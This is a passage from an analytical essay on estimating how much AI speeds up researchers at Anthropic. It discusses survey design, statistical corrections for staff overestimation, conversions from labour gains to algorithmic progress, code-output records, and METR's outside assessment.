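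Comments can also reveal who wrote them, because colleagues may recognise a project or a turn of phrase. An AI model with access to the company's internal messages could probably match writing styles faster than a manager could. The administrator should paraphrase comments before passing them on, and withhold login records and submission times from the company.

An outside administrator is also less useful if the company controls what it may publish. Anthropic could have vetoed both METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey and the later review of its August report, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. A staff survey needs similar terms in place before it begins. At a minimum, the administrator should be free to publish the questions, how many people were invited and how many replied, the distribution of answers, and whether the company removed anything. Otherwise,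 even if all staff answer honestly, the company could wait for the results and release only those it likes.

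## Adjusting the reported multiplier for bias

Staff who answer honestly can still make the same mistake, so the surveyor may have to correct the figure after collecting it. Companies already do this informally. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic, citing METR's research on overestimates, thought the true gain from Mythos Preview was a bit lower than the 4× its staff estimated. But "a bit lower" could mean 3.8× or 2.7×. A useful correction states its size, gives evidence for that size, and includes a range.

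### Dividing or subtracting

The simplest correction assumes that staff overestimate their speed-up by as much as developers did in METR's first trial. Those developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured multiplier was 0.84×. METR describes this error as about 40 percentage points of task time, so readers may be inclined to subtract it from other estimates. The error can also be expressed as a ratio of 1.49 (1.25 ÷ 0.84) or as a difference of 0.41 between the multipliers. The table applies each version to three figures that Anthropic's staff have given.

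| Correction | Reported 1.5× | Reported 4× | Reported 12× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the multiplier by 1.49 | 1.0× | 2.7× | 8.1× |
| Subtract 39 points from the time saving | 0.95× | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| Subtract 0.41 from the multiplier | 1.1× | 3.6× | 11.6× |

For the middle row, a multiplier of 4× means a time saving of 75%. Subtracting 39 percentage points leaves 36%, so the work takes 64% as long as it would without AI. The adjusted multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6×.

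All three corrections turn 1.25× into 0.84×, so the trial can't show which one is right for a report of 4×. Subtracting points of time saving looks least plausible for large multipliers, because it can't give more than about 2.6×, even if someone says AI finishes their work instantly. Dividing has somewhat better support. METR thinks people's errors are plausibly multiplicative, so that someone who overstates a small gain by half would also overstate a large one by half. Dividing also gives the same result whether the surveyor works with times or speeds.

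The choice between subtracting and dividing has already affected public argument. A commenter on the forum version of Redwood Research's post agreed that the 4× should come down by the gap METR found, and suggested that the real figure was perhaps 1.5× at most. That is close to the result of subtracting, whereas dividing gives 2.7× from the same trial.

Neither 2.7× nor 1.6× is an estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff. The 95% interval for the measured multiplier ran from 0.72× to 0.98×, so the ratio between perceived and measured speed is uncertain, and 4× could become anything from 2.3× to 3.1×. Developers in the trial also used much weaker models, and Becker and colleagues caution against generalising from the results. Over-optimism, which they list among the five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown, may have led developers to use AI on tasks where it didn't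 help. If the overestimate partly caused the slowdown, the ratio could shrink as AI becomes useful for more tasks.

The error may also depend on when the company runs the survey. Another commenter on the Redwood Research post noticed that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it sped up enormously, and not yet of the tasks that now take up most of their time. If this is common, a survey taken in launch week needs a larger correction than one taken three months later.

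Some respondents may already have corrected their own answers, as METR suspects its staff did. If laboratory staff have done the same, dividing by 1.49 would correct the same error twice. The questionnaire can ask respondents whether they lowered their answers to correct for overestimation.

### Measuring some of the respondents

A company can measure the actual speed-up for some of its own respondents instead of relying on an estimate of survey error from another trial. Epidemiologists call this regression calibration and use it when an accurate measurement is too expensive to make on everyone. For example, nutrition researchers might send thousands of people a diet questionnaire but collect detailed food records from only a few.

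*Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* describes three steps. Researchers estimate the true value to expect for each reported value, use those expected values in place of the reports, and widen the final range to allow for the uncertainty this adds. In a staff survey, the first step could be to fit a line to the people the company has measured:

log *M* = *a* + *b* × log *R*

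Here *R* is the multiplier a person reported and *M* is the one the company measured.

Suppose 130 people report speed-ups with a geometric mean of 4×. The company picks 20 of them at random and measures their speed-up by tossing a coin for each task to decide whether they may use AI on it. It finds that *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.4.

| Reported | Expected from the line | Equivalent to dividing by |
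|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.4 |
| 4× | 1.9× | 2.1 |
| 8× | 2.5× | 3.2 |

The corrected figure for the whole group is therefore 1.9×. Dividing every answer by the same number would be right only if *b* were 1. A lower *b* means people's reports differ more than their gains do, so the highest reports need the largest corrections.

The 20 people should give their estimates before they see their measurements, which will be noisy. METR's first trial estimated the average effect of AI to within about 17% either way, but each developer completed only about 15 tasks. Judging by the width of the trial's interval, a single developer's multiplier would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.9. This noise doesn't bias the line but makes it less certain. If the logarithms of the measured multipliers scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% range for the group runs from about 1.6×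 to 2.3×.

The 20 measurements alone would give a range almost as narrow. If the reports have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log scale, the other 110 survey answers add about as much precision as measuring four more people. *Home Endotoxin Exposure and Wheeze in Infants*, which applied regression calibration to a household pollutant, likewise notes that the method can remove bias but can't increase a study's statistical power.

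*Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* recommends choosing the people to measure at random, rather than choosing those with the most extreme answers, who may seem to reveal the most about the calibration line. In simulations of a study that used waist measurements in place of a direct measure of abdominal fat, choosing extreme cases made the estimates slightly more efficient in some conditions. But regression calibration then had more bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

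Choosing staff at random helps only if the people chosen agree to take part. If those who gain most from AI refuse, as METR suspects happened in its second trial, the line will be fitted only to their colleagues' data and the correction will be too large. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to persuade more people to follow the rules.

A company might instead compare reports with time logs, which are cheaper but imperfect. Nutrition researchers have the same difficulty, because food records contain errors too. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* advises anyone who calibrates against an imperfect measure to show how the result changes under different assumptions about that measure's errors. The review also recommends including other characteristics that affect the relationship, which for laboratory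 staff would probably include job type and experience with the model.

Regression calibration corrects survey answers towards whatever the company measured. If staff reported how much more value they produce but the company's trial measured speed on fixed tasks, the corrected figure will estimate speed on those tasks. The correction may also stop being accurate when a new model arrives, so the company would need to measure a few people again.

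### Corrections from similar cases

A company that has no measurements of its own staff can adjust their estimates by how far similar estimates have missed in the past. This is called reference-class adjustment, and governments use it for large projects, whose planners tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing spending proposals, requires officials to adjust for this optimism bias at the outset. They should base the adjustment on their organisation's average past error, or use generic figures if it has no record of this.

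HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives generic upper adjustments for optimism bias in construction or purchase costs of 24% for a standard building, 66% for a non-standard civil engineering project, and 200% for equipment and development. These are averages from past projects at an early stage of planning, so some projects need larger adjustments. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) provides similar figures for the UK's Department for Transport.

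The method is useful because it ignores the planners' reasons for thinking their project will be different. But someone still has to choose the project's class, and the adjustment for "equipment and development" is eight times as large as the one for a standard building.

For AI speed-up, the class is tiny. Three studies described earlier allow a comparison between estimated and measured multipliers:

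| Study | Estimated | Measured | Ratio | What 4× becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | 1.25× | 0.84× | 1.49 | 2.7× |
| Yu and colleagues' simple tasks | 2.3× | 1.09× | 2.1 | 1.9× |
| GitHub Copilot trial | 1.54× | 2.27× | 0.68 | 5.9× |

The Copilot row assumes that both percentages are savings in time. The geometric mean of the ratios is about 1.3, and dividing by it would reduce a reported 4× to 3.1×. But the ratios differ so much that their average means little. The standard deviation of their logarithms is almost 0.6, so a fourth study could easily give a ratio below 1 or above 2. None of the three studies took place in an AI laboratory.

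A laboratory could build a better reference class from its own trials. Before each trial of a new model, it could ask staff to estimate the result, then use the average ratio between estimated and measured results to correct the next survey.

HM Treasury lets officials reduce the adjustment as they deal with specific risks. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes a hypothetical £100 million project with an initial adjustment of £66 million. The planners pay £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million, so the adjustment falls to £36 million. Similarly, a surveyor who replaces people's recollections with accurate time logs removes one source of error and should use a smaller correction.

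Lowering the estimated benefit in a spending proposal is cautious, because it makes the government less likely to waste money. But lowering the estimated speed-up used for a capability threshold is less cautious, because it makes the laboratory less likely to take further safety measures. A laboratory should therefore need stronger evidence to lower its staff's figure than to leave it unchanged.

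### Anchoring vignettes

Two engineers with the same gain may describe it differently, one as "twice as productive" and the other as "a third more". Anchoring vignettes, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed for international surveys, correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same fictional people. For example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for each group's ratings of the fictional citizens.

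In a staff survey, every respondent would read a few short descriptions of imaginary colleagues and estimate each one's multiplier before estimating their own. One might read:

> Priya used AI to write a data-loading script in one day, which would have taken her three days by hand. She spent the time she saved on experiments that her team needed. AI did not help with the rest of her work that month.

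Suppose a panel has agreed beforehand that three such colleagues have multipliers of 1.1×, 1.5× and 3×. Two engineers, Maya and Leo, give these answers:

| | Colleague at 1.1× | Colleague at 1.5× | Colleague at 3× | Own gain | Own gain, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1.2× | 2× | 5× | 4× | 2.5× |
| Leo | 1.1× | 1.5× | 3× | 2× | 2× |

Maya puts herself about three-quarters of the way from the second colleague (1.5×) to the third (3×) on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.5×. Her answer was double Leo's, but most of the difference came from how they use numbers.

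The method assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the imaginary colleagues, and that everyone understands the descriptions the same way. An engineer who wants a model released might rate the colleagues honestly and then understate their own gain, which would violate the first assumption.

Vignettes also can't correct a false memory. They state how long the work took and how long it would have taken without AI, but Maya has to estimate both times for her own work. If she has forgotten the hours she spent repairing AI's code, she will place herself too high among the colleagues described, and rescaling will preserve the error. The developers in METR's first trial would probably have made this mistake. Vignettes are therefore most useful for comparing teams or companies that may use numbers differently. They also make the questionnaire longer, and nobody appears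 to have tested them on AI productivity.

### A Bayesian model with a bias term

A Bayesian model combines the survey with what the surveyor believed beforehand, and includes the likely bias as an uncertain quantity of its own. In logarithms, the model is

log *R* = log *M* + log *B* + error

where *R* is the geometric mean that staff reported, *M* is the true multiplier, *B* is the factor by which staff overstate it, and the error comes from surveying only some of them. The survey provides one number and the model has two main unknowns, so the answers alone can't separate a large gain from a large exaggeration. The surveyor has to bring in information about *B* from elsewhere.

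Suppose *M* is the average serial labour acceleration of the staff. The following inputs are illustrative:

| Input | Central value | Logarithm | Standard deviation of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported multiplier | 4× | 1.39 | 0.1 |
| Bias factor | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Outside estimate of the true multiplier | 1.8× | 0.59 | 0.4 |

The standard deviation of 0.5 gives the bias factor a 95% chance of lying between about 0.6 and 4. This range is wide, but the results of the three studies above are at least as spread out. The outside estimate, which statisticians call the prior, is what a well-informed person would believe without the survey.

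The calculation takes three steps:

1. *Correct the survey.* The corrected logarithm is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, or about 2.7×. Its variance is 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26.
2. *Find the weights.* Each estimate's weight is 1 divided by its variance. The survey gets 1 ÷ 0.26 = 3.85, and the outside estimate gets 1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25.
3. *Take the weighted average.* This is (3.85 × 0.98 + 6.25 × 0.59) ÷ 10.1 = 0.74, or about 2.1×.

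The result has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √10.1, or 0.31, which gives a 95% range of about 1.1× to 3.9×. The survey gets only 38% of the weight because the surveyor is so unsure of the bias.

The result depends heavily on the outside estimate, which is hard to choose well. The 1.8× used here lies between Greenblatt's guess of about 1.55× and Kwa's 2.5×. Using 1.55× would lower the result to 1.9×, and using 2.5× would raise it to 2.6×. Greenblatt's guess also draws on conversations with Anthropic employees, so it isn't fully independent of staff survey answers.

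People at the same company can suggest very different priors. In a podcast in February 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, while the median answer in that month's staff poll was a gain of 100%. Amodei may have meant the company's overall progress rather than each person's output, which would explain much of the difference.

The next table changes the assumptions about bias and sample size, but keeps the same prior.

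| Assumption | Result | 95% range | Chance that *M* exceeds 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overstate by about 1.5 | 2.1× | 1.1× to 3.9× | 56% |
| The same, with ten times as many respondents | 2.1× | 1.1× to 3.9× | 56% |
| The same, with half the uncertainty about bias | 2.4× | 1.5× to 3.7× | 77% |
| Bias could go either way (centred on 1) | 2.4× | 1.3× to 4.5× | 74% |
| Staff understate (centred on 0.8) | 2.7× | 1.4× to 4.9× | 82% |
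| No bias at all | 3.8× | 3.2× to 4.6× | Over 99% |

Surveying ten times as many people reduces the sampling error from 0.1 to about 0.03, but narrows the final range by less than 1% on a logarithmic scale. Halving the uncertainty about bias narrows it by 29%. A company with money for either would do better to measure 20 people carefully than to send the questionnaire to another thousand. (The central result rises in that row because the survey, now more trustworthy, gets more weight.)

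The row in which bias could go either way may best suit a survey that informs a safety decision. A survey's framing can push answers down, as METR suspected with Opus 4.6, while pride, equity and misjudgement can push them up. A surveyor who can't say which effect is larger has no good reason to assume the true figure is below the reported one. The result still falls from 4× to 2.4×, but only because the prior is lower than the survey's figure.

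The final row omits the bias term. Its range is by far the narrowest and looks the most scientific, but it depends on the assumption that staff are exactly right on average.

### Reporting the correction

A company that publishes a corrected figure should also publish the raw answers, grouped where necessary to protect respondents, so that readers who disagree about the bias can redo the calculation. It should also publish the survey's wording and conditions. Anthropic later gave more details of the Mythos Preview poll in its system card for Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed those details.

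The company should also write down its correction before it sees any survey answers, including the scale, the bias factor, the prior and the evidence for each. Otherwise it could divide if it wanted a high figure and subtract if it wanted a low one, and defend either choice by citing METR. If the company gives the plan to an outside reviewer beforehand, the reviewer can confirm that the plan did not change. If the company later finds a good reason to depart from the plan, it can publish both results.

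Reporting several adjusted multipliers is better than reporting one, and at least one should assume that staff understate the gain. In a similar Treasury example, the net value of an imaginary public service falls from £582,000 to £507,000 if equipment costs 20% more than expected, and to £432,000 if it costs 40% more.

The Treasury also calculates a switching value, which is how far an assumption would have to change to alter the conclusion. The same imaginary service needs an initial investment of £2 million, and would stop being worthwhile if that rose to about £2.58 million. For a survey, the switching value could be the bias factor at which the corrected multiplier crosses a threshold that matters to the decision. If the threshold were 2× and staff reported 4×, simple division would put the corrected multiplier below the threshold once staff overstated their gains by more than a factor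 of 2. In the Bayesian model, which also uses the lower outside estimate, a factor of about 1.7 would be enough.

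## Checking the survey against output records and the pace of progress

If AI makes staff four times as useful, they should be producing more, and the company's models should be improving faster. A company has records of both that don't depend on anyone's memory. To use them, the surveyor has to work out how much extra output or progress a given multiplier would cause.

### Converting labour into progress

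Greenblatt published a simple conversion with Redwood Research's criticism of the 4× poll. He assumes that if staff worked *X* times as fast and also had *X* times as much computing power for experiments, they would improve algorithms *X* times as fast. If only the staff speed up, they spend more of their time waiting for experiments. He estimates the effect as

*A* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *A* is the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up, *L* is the serial labour acceleration and *C* is the growth in computing power for experiments. With *C* fixed at 1, a labour gain of 4× speeds up algorithmic progress by about 2.1×.

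Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which faster staff don't provide. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to this and two-thirds to algorithms, so the progress multiplier is

*P* = ⅔ × *A* + ⅓

For a labour gain of 4×, this gives about 1.75×.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent on labour and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies all three exponents to figures from earlier sections.

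| Serial labour acceleration | Progress, exponent 0.3 | Progress, exponent 0.55 | Progress, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 2.5× (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| 4× (staff poll, April 2026) | 1.3× | 1.75× | 2.1× |
| 12× (Slack polls, October 2026) | 1.7× | 2.9× | 4.1× |
| **Labour gain needed to double progress** | **21×** | **5.3×** | **3.7×** |

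A company could therefore know its labour gain exactly and still not know whether its pace of progress had doubled. If the labour gain is 4×, that depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

The conversion describes the immediate effect of staff working faster. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Greenblatt trusts it only for changes of less than about 30×.

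### Anthropic's tenfold claim

In April, Anthropic gave a much more reassuring conversion from uplift to progress, writing that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If it observed 4×, the required uplift is about 40×. In Greenblatt's model, a 40× uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. In the AI Futures Project's model, as he understands it, an uplift of only about 8× would be enough to double the pace.

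Two changes to Greenblatt's assumptions would produce Anthropic's figure. One is to lower the exponent to about 0.25, slightly below the lowest value he finds plausible. The other is to make labour and computing power harder to substitute for each other. Greenblatt uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of about 0.55 and the same shares, staff would need to be about 40 times as fast to double progress, because they would soon run short of computing power for experiments. At 0.5, no increase in staff speed would be enough to double progress.

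Anthropic has not published its model, so outsiders can't tell whether the company assumed something like this. Anthropic may also have meant that the survey answer, which Greenblatt suspects mostly captures "vibes", would have to reach 40×. That claim would be about how staff answer surveys and would need its own evidence.

### What eight times as much code implies

Software companies record code more completely than any other output. Anthropic warned that its eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. In July, Kwa tried to estimate the gain that the rise implied.

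He began with another Cobb-Douglas formula, this time for one researcher's work. If *β* is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, *M* is the rise in code output, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then the researcher's total output rises by a factor of

*U* = *M*^*β*

With half the time spent coding, *U* is 8^0.5, or about 2.8×. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The choice matters a good deal, since *U* is 2.3× at 40%, 3.5× at 60%, and under 2× when the share is below a third.

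The formula also assumes a particular degree of substitutability between code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, planning and reading results. If the two are strong complements, like left and right shoes, extra code is of little use without extra thinking. If they are close substitutes, a researcher can concentrate on code and gain almost as much. Kwa recalculated the gain for different elasticities, holding the rise in code at 8×:

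| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The total hardly changes because two effects offset each other. Where code is a poor substitute for other work, people move their time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding far more productive. That speed-up frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. Where code is a good substitute, people move their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same output.

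The close agreement is partly luck, because it is strongest when output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. Even so, Kwa's approach gives surveyors a reason to count output rather than ask how much faster coding has become. If staff correctly reported that they code eight times as fast, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give total gains from 2.2× to 4.5×. Knowing instead that they produce eight times as much code would narrow the range to between 2.75× and 2.91×.

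An eightfold rise in code output also rules out the most extreme bottleneck, in which each piece of code is useless without a fixed amount of other work. In that case, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output, even if AI wrote the code instantly.

### Objections to counting code

The calculation so far treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written before AI. Kwa first relaxed this by assuming AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than code where mistakes are costly. That reduced the estimated gain to between 2.3× and 2.7×.

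AI may also write more lines of code for the same task. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long when they could use it. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83. If that figure applies to Anthropic, the rise in code, corrected for length, is about 4.4× rather than 8×, and the researcher's gain falls to between 1.8× and 2.1×.

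Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It reached 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Switching from human to AI authors can inflate the count only once, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones. But he concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it become more bloated.

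Some new code does something new but barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. He argues that such code can't be completely worthless if people choose their work sensibly. Someone who gets a 25-fold speed-up on a tool, and chooses to spend an hour on it rather than on ordinary coding, must think the tool is worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand.

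However, people may not choose sensibly. Kwa suspects that coding with AI is often more fun than coding used to be, which could lead researchers to spend more time on it than the work justifies. This would raise the code count without raising the value of their research, and the error would probably grow as the tools improved. A commenter on Kwa's note described a related limit. Their team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

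Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5×. This could be too low, because he assumed that AI doesn't help with work outside coding. If AI made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8× to 3.2×.

He also converted his result into progress, but used only the first of Greenblatt's two steps. By that method, a labour gain of 2.83× speeds up progress by 1.77×, and doubling the pace of progress takes a labour gain of about 3.5×. The second step accounts for the third of progress that comes from training with more computing power. Including it lowers the 1.77× to about 1.5× and raises the labour gain needed for a doubling to the 5.3× in the table above. The two men's figures for a doubling differ because of this step, not because they disagree about the value of labour.

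### Anthropic's employment study

Kwa had only company-wide totals, which could rise because Anthropic hired better engineers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to a Chinese news report, 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the study used the company's employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, staff surveys and hiring scorecards, as well as 17 interviews.

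A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that commits per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted AI agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters added much more code afterwards. Engineers deleted or reverted AI-written code no more often than human-written code.

This partly answers the objection about quality, because bad code tends to get reverted. It doesn't answer the objection about barely useful code, because there is no need to revert a working tool that people have stopped using. The researchers also acknowledge that adoption was not random. Engineers may have started using agents just as they began projects that needed a lot of new code, which would make the agents look more productive than they were.

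The 5.1× rise has a different baseline from Kwa's 8×. His formula converts it to 2.3×, but that is the gain since December, when engineers already used AI heavily. Over a similar period, Kwa's figures for lines of code rose only 3.2×, from 2.5 to 8 times the old level. The gap may partly reflect the slightly different periods, but engineers may also have been splitting their work into smaller commits, so the choice of unit alone could change the result.

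Agent hours measure productivity even less well. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked, and for 19 hours in the research organisation. But according to the Korean summary, agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents worked for only a little over one hour.

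Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The share of time employees spend managing agents and building tools to monitor them rose from 10% to 22%. IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) reports that technical staff spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier. These figures suggest that AI has helped much less with the rest of the job than with coding, though people may also hold more meetings because coding takes less of their time.

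The same article reports that 27% of respondents to an April 2026 staff survey said Claude had made them more productive, while a poll from the same spring found an average gain of 4×. Despite the apparent conflict, both results could be right if staff were answering an open question about how their work had changed, because 27% would then be the share who thought to mention productivity.

Anthropic published the study shortly before its stock market listing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian report in which outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives and framing. The study uses better data than a poll, but it comes from an employer with the same interests.

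### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic produced the closest thing to an independent check on the company's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models.

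The evidence Anthropic redacted included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access would not find a clear answer in it. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

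The main public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, a rise of 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after would give a ratio of 1.9×.

| METR's analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
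|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval: 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range in the second row comes largely from the choice of scale, which determines how much harder one task is rated than another. A scale that spreads out the hardest tasks makes recent gains look larger. METR found that most of the alternative scales fitted the data about equally well.

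METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4× when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later increase.

Mowshowitz notes that unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×, and that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. An outsider who checks a staff survey against public benchmarks may therefore miss part of the acceleration.

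METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the increase. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. One researcher described a plausible mechanism in an interview, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them.

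METR gave little weight to the Slack polls, which concern people's own work, while METR was estimating how fast the models improve.

### Working back from progress to labour

Greenblatt's formula also works in reverse. Suppose progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. AI then accounts for a progress multiplier of 1.8×, which requires a serial labour acceleration of about 4.2×. If overall progress were 1.3× or 3× the old rate, the required acceleration would be 1.7× or 9×. With progress at 2×, an exponent of 0.7 gives 3× and an exponent of 0.3 gives 14×.

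These figures are relative to 2024 and most of 2025, when staff already had some help from AI, whereas the productivity poll compared working with AI to working without it. If AI had already made staff 1.2 times as useful in that earlier period, the comparable figure would be about 5×.

Cotra's estimate is higher. She estimates that doubling progress through better algorithms requires algorithmic progress to go two to three times as fast. She squares this because she assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, which gives a required labour gain of 4× to 9×. But faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to hold progress at the new rate. After several months, she thinks the necessary gain may be about 10×, though much more or less is plausible.

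Cotra says this agrees surprisingly well with the 12× from staff. The agreement only weakly supports the poll, because her allowance for harder ideas is a guess. Without it, Greenblatt's formula converts 12× into a progress multiplier of 2.9×, near the top of METR's range. An average of 12× could easily be too high by half and still look consistent with everything METR published.

### What the checks imply for the 4× answer

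METR's assessment is a poor test of the spring poll. It describes October, after staff had moved on to stronger models. It also reflects the work of several generations of AI, because researchers build each new model with the help of earlier ones. For the same reason, Anthropic argued in April that even if AI had caused the jump in progress at Mythos Preview, an older model would have been responsible. Greenblatt replied that this made matters worse, since the newer, more capable model should speed up research even more.

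The code records are closer in time to the 4× poll, which Kwa dates to March 2026. In that quarter, code per person was 5.8 times its old level, not 8 times. His basic formula then gives a gain of 2.4×, or 1.8× after the correction for verbosity. For 4× to be right, AI would also have to have made everything other than coding about 2.8 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

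A misunderstanding about which quantity to estimate could explain much of the difference. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median speed multiplier was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median value multipliers. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed and the same ratio applies to them, their 4× corresponds to a value multiplier of 1.9× to 2.7×.

| Evidence | Period | Implied serial labour acceleration |
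|---|---|---|
| Productivity poll, at face value | March 2026 | 4× |
| Productivity poll, read as speed and converted to value | March 2026 | 1.9× to 2.7× |
| Merged code, 5.8× | January to March 2026 | 2.4×, or 1.8× if AI code is wordier |
| Merged code, 8× | April to June 2026 | 2.8×, or 2.1× if AI code is wordier |
| METR's progress estimate, 80% due to AI | October 2026 | 4.2×, or perhaps 10× if ideas are getting harder to find |
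| Slack polls, at face value | October 2026 | 12× |

The second row equates a value multiplier with serial labour acceleration, which is only roughly right. The rows also aren't independent, because Anthropic supplied nearly all the data behind them.

The rise in reported speed-up between polls is easier to believe than the level in any one poll. If staff overstate every model's benefit by the same factor, the error cancels out in the ratio between two models. Reported gains roughly doubled between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and in METR's randomised pilot, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. However, the pilot tested Fable 5 rather than Mythos Preview, and its task, speeding up a training script, suits AI.

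The spring evidence best supports a serial labour acceleration of roughly 2× to 2.7×, which Greenblatt's formula converts into progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic was therefore probably right in April that AI had not doubled its progress, but probably wrong about how far short it fell. If the exponent is 0.3, the labour gain would have needed to grow about ninefold from 2.4× to double progress, which is close to Anthropic's claim. With Greenblatt's preferred exponent of 0.55, it would have needed to grow only 2.2-fold, and staff reported a threefold rise between March and October.

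## Scoring forecasts of research speed-up

Anthropic wrote in April that doubling its progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. This was partly a forecast, but nobody can score it because Anthropic gave no date or probability. Staff estimates of their current gain have a similar problem, because nobody can repeat the same month without AI.

A company can check staff forecasts of speed-up against later trial results. If an engineer says in January that there is a 60% chance that a trial in June will show a twofold speed-up, colleagues can check in July whether it did. After a few dozen such forecasts, the company has some idea of how far to trust that engineer's other estimates.

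The forecast has to be about something the company will measure. The repeat survey METR plans for its technical workers would test only how well they predict their own answers, so someone who overstates their gain by half in both years could still get a perfect score.

### Questions that can be resolved

A forecasting question is resolvable if people who disagree about AI will agree on the answer once the resolution date has passed. The question must specify a quantity, a data source, a resolution date and a judge.

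| | "AI will double our productivity" | Resolvable version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Could be speed, value or progress | Average time per task with the newest model, as a share of the time with Opus 4.6 |
| Data source | None | A randomised trial of at least 200 tasks |
| Date | None | 30 June 2027 |
| Judge | Whoever is speaking | A named statistician outside the company |

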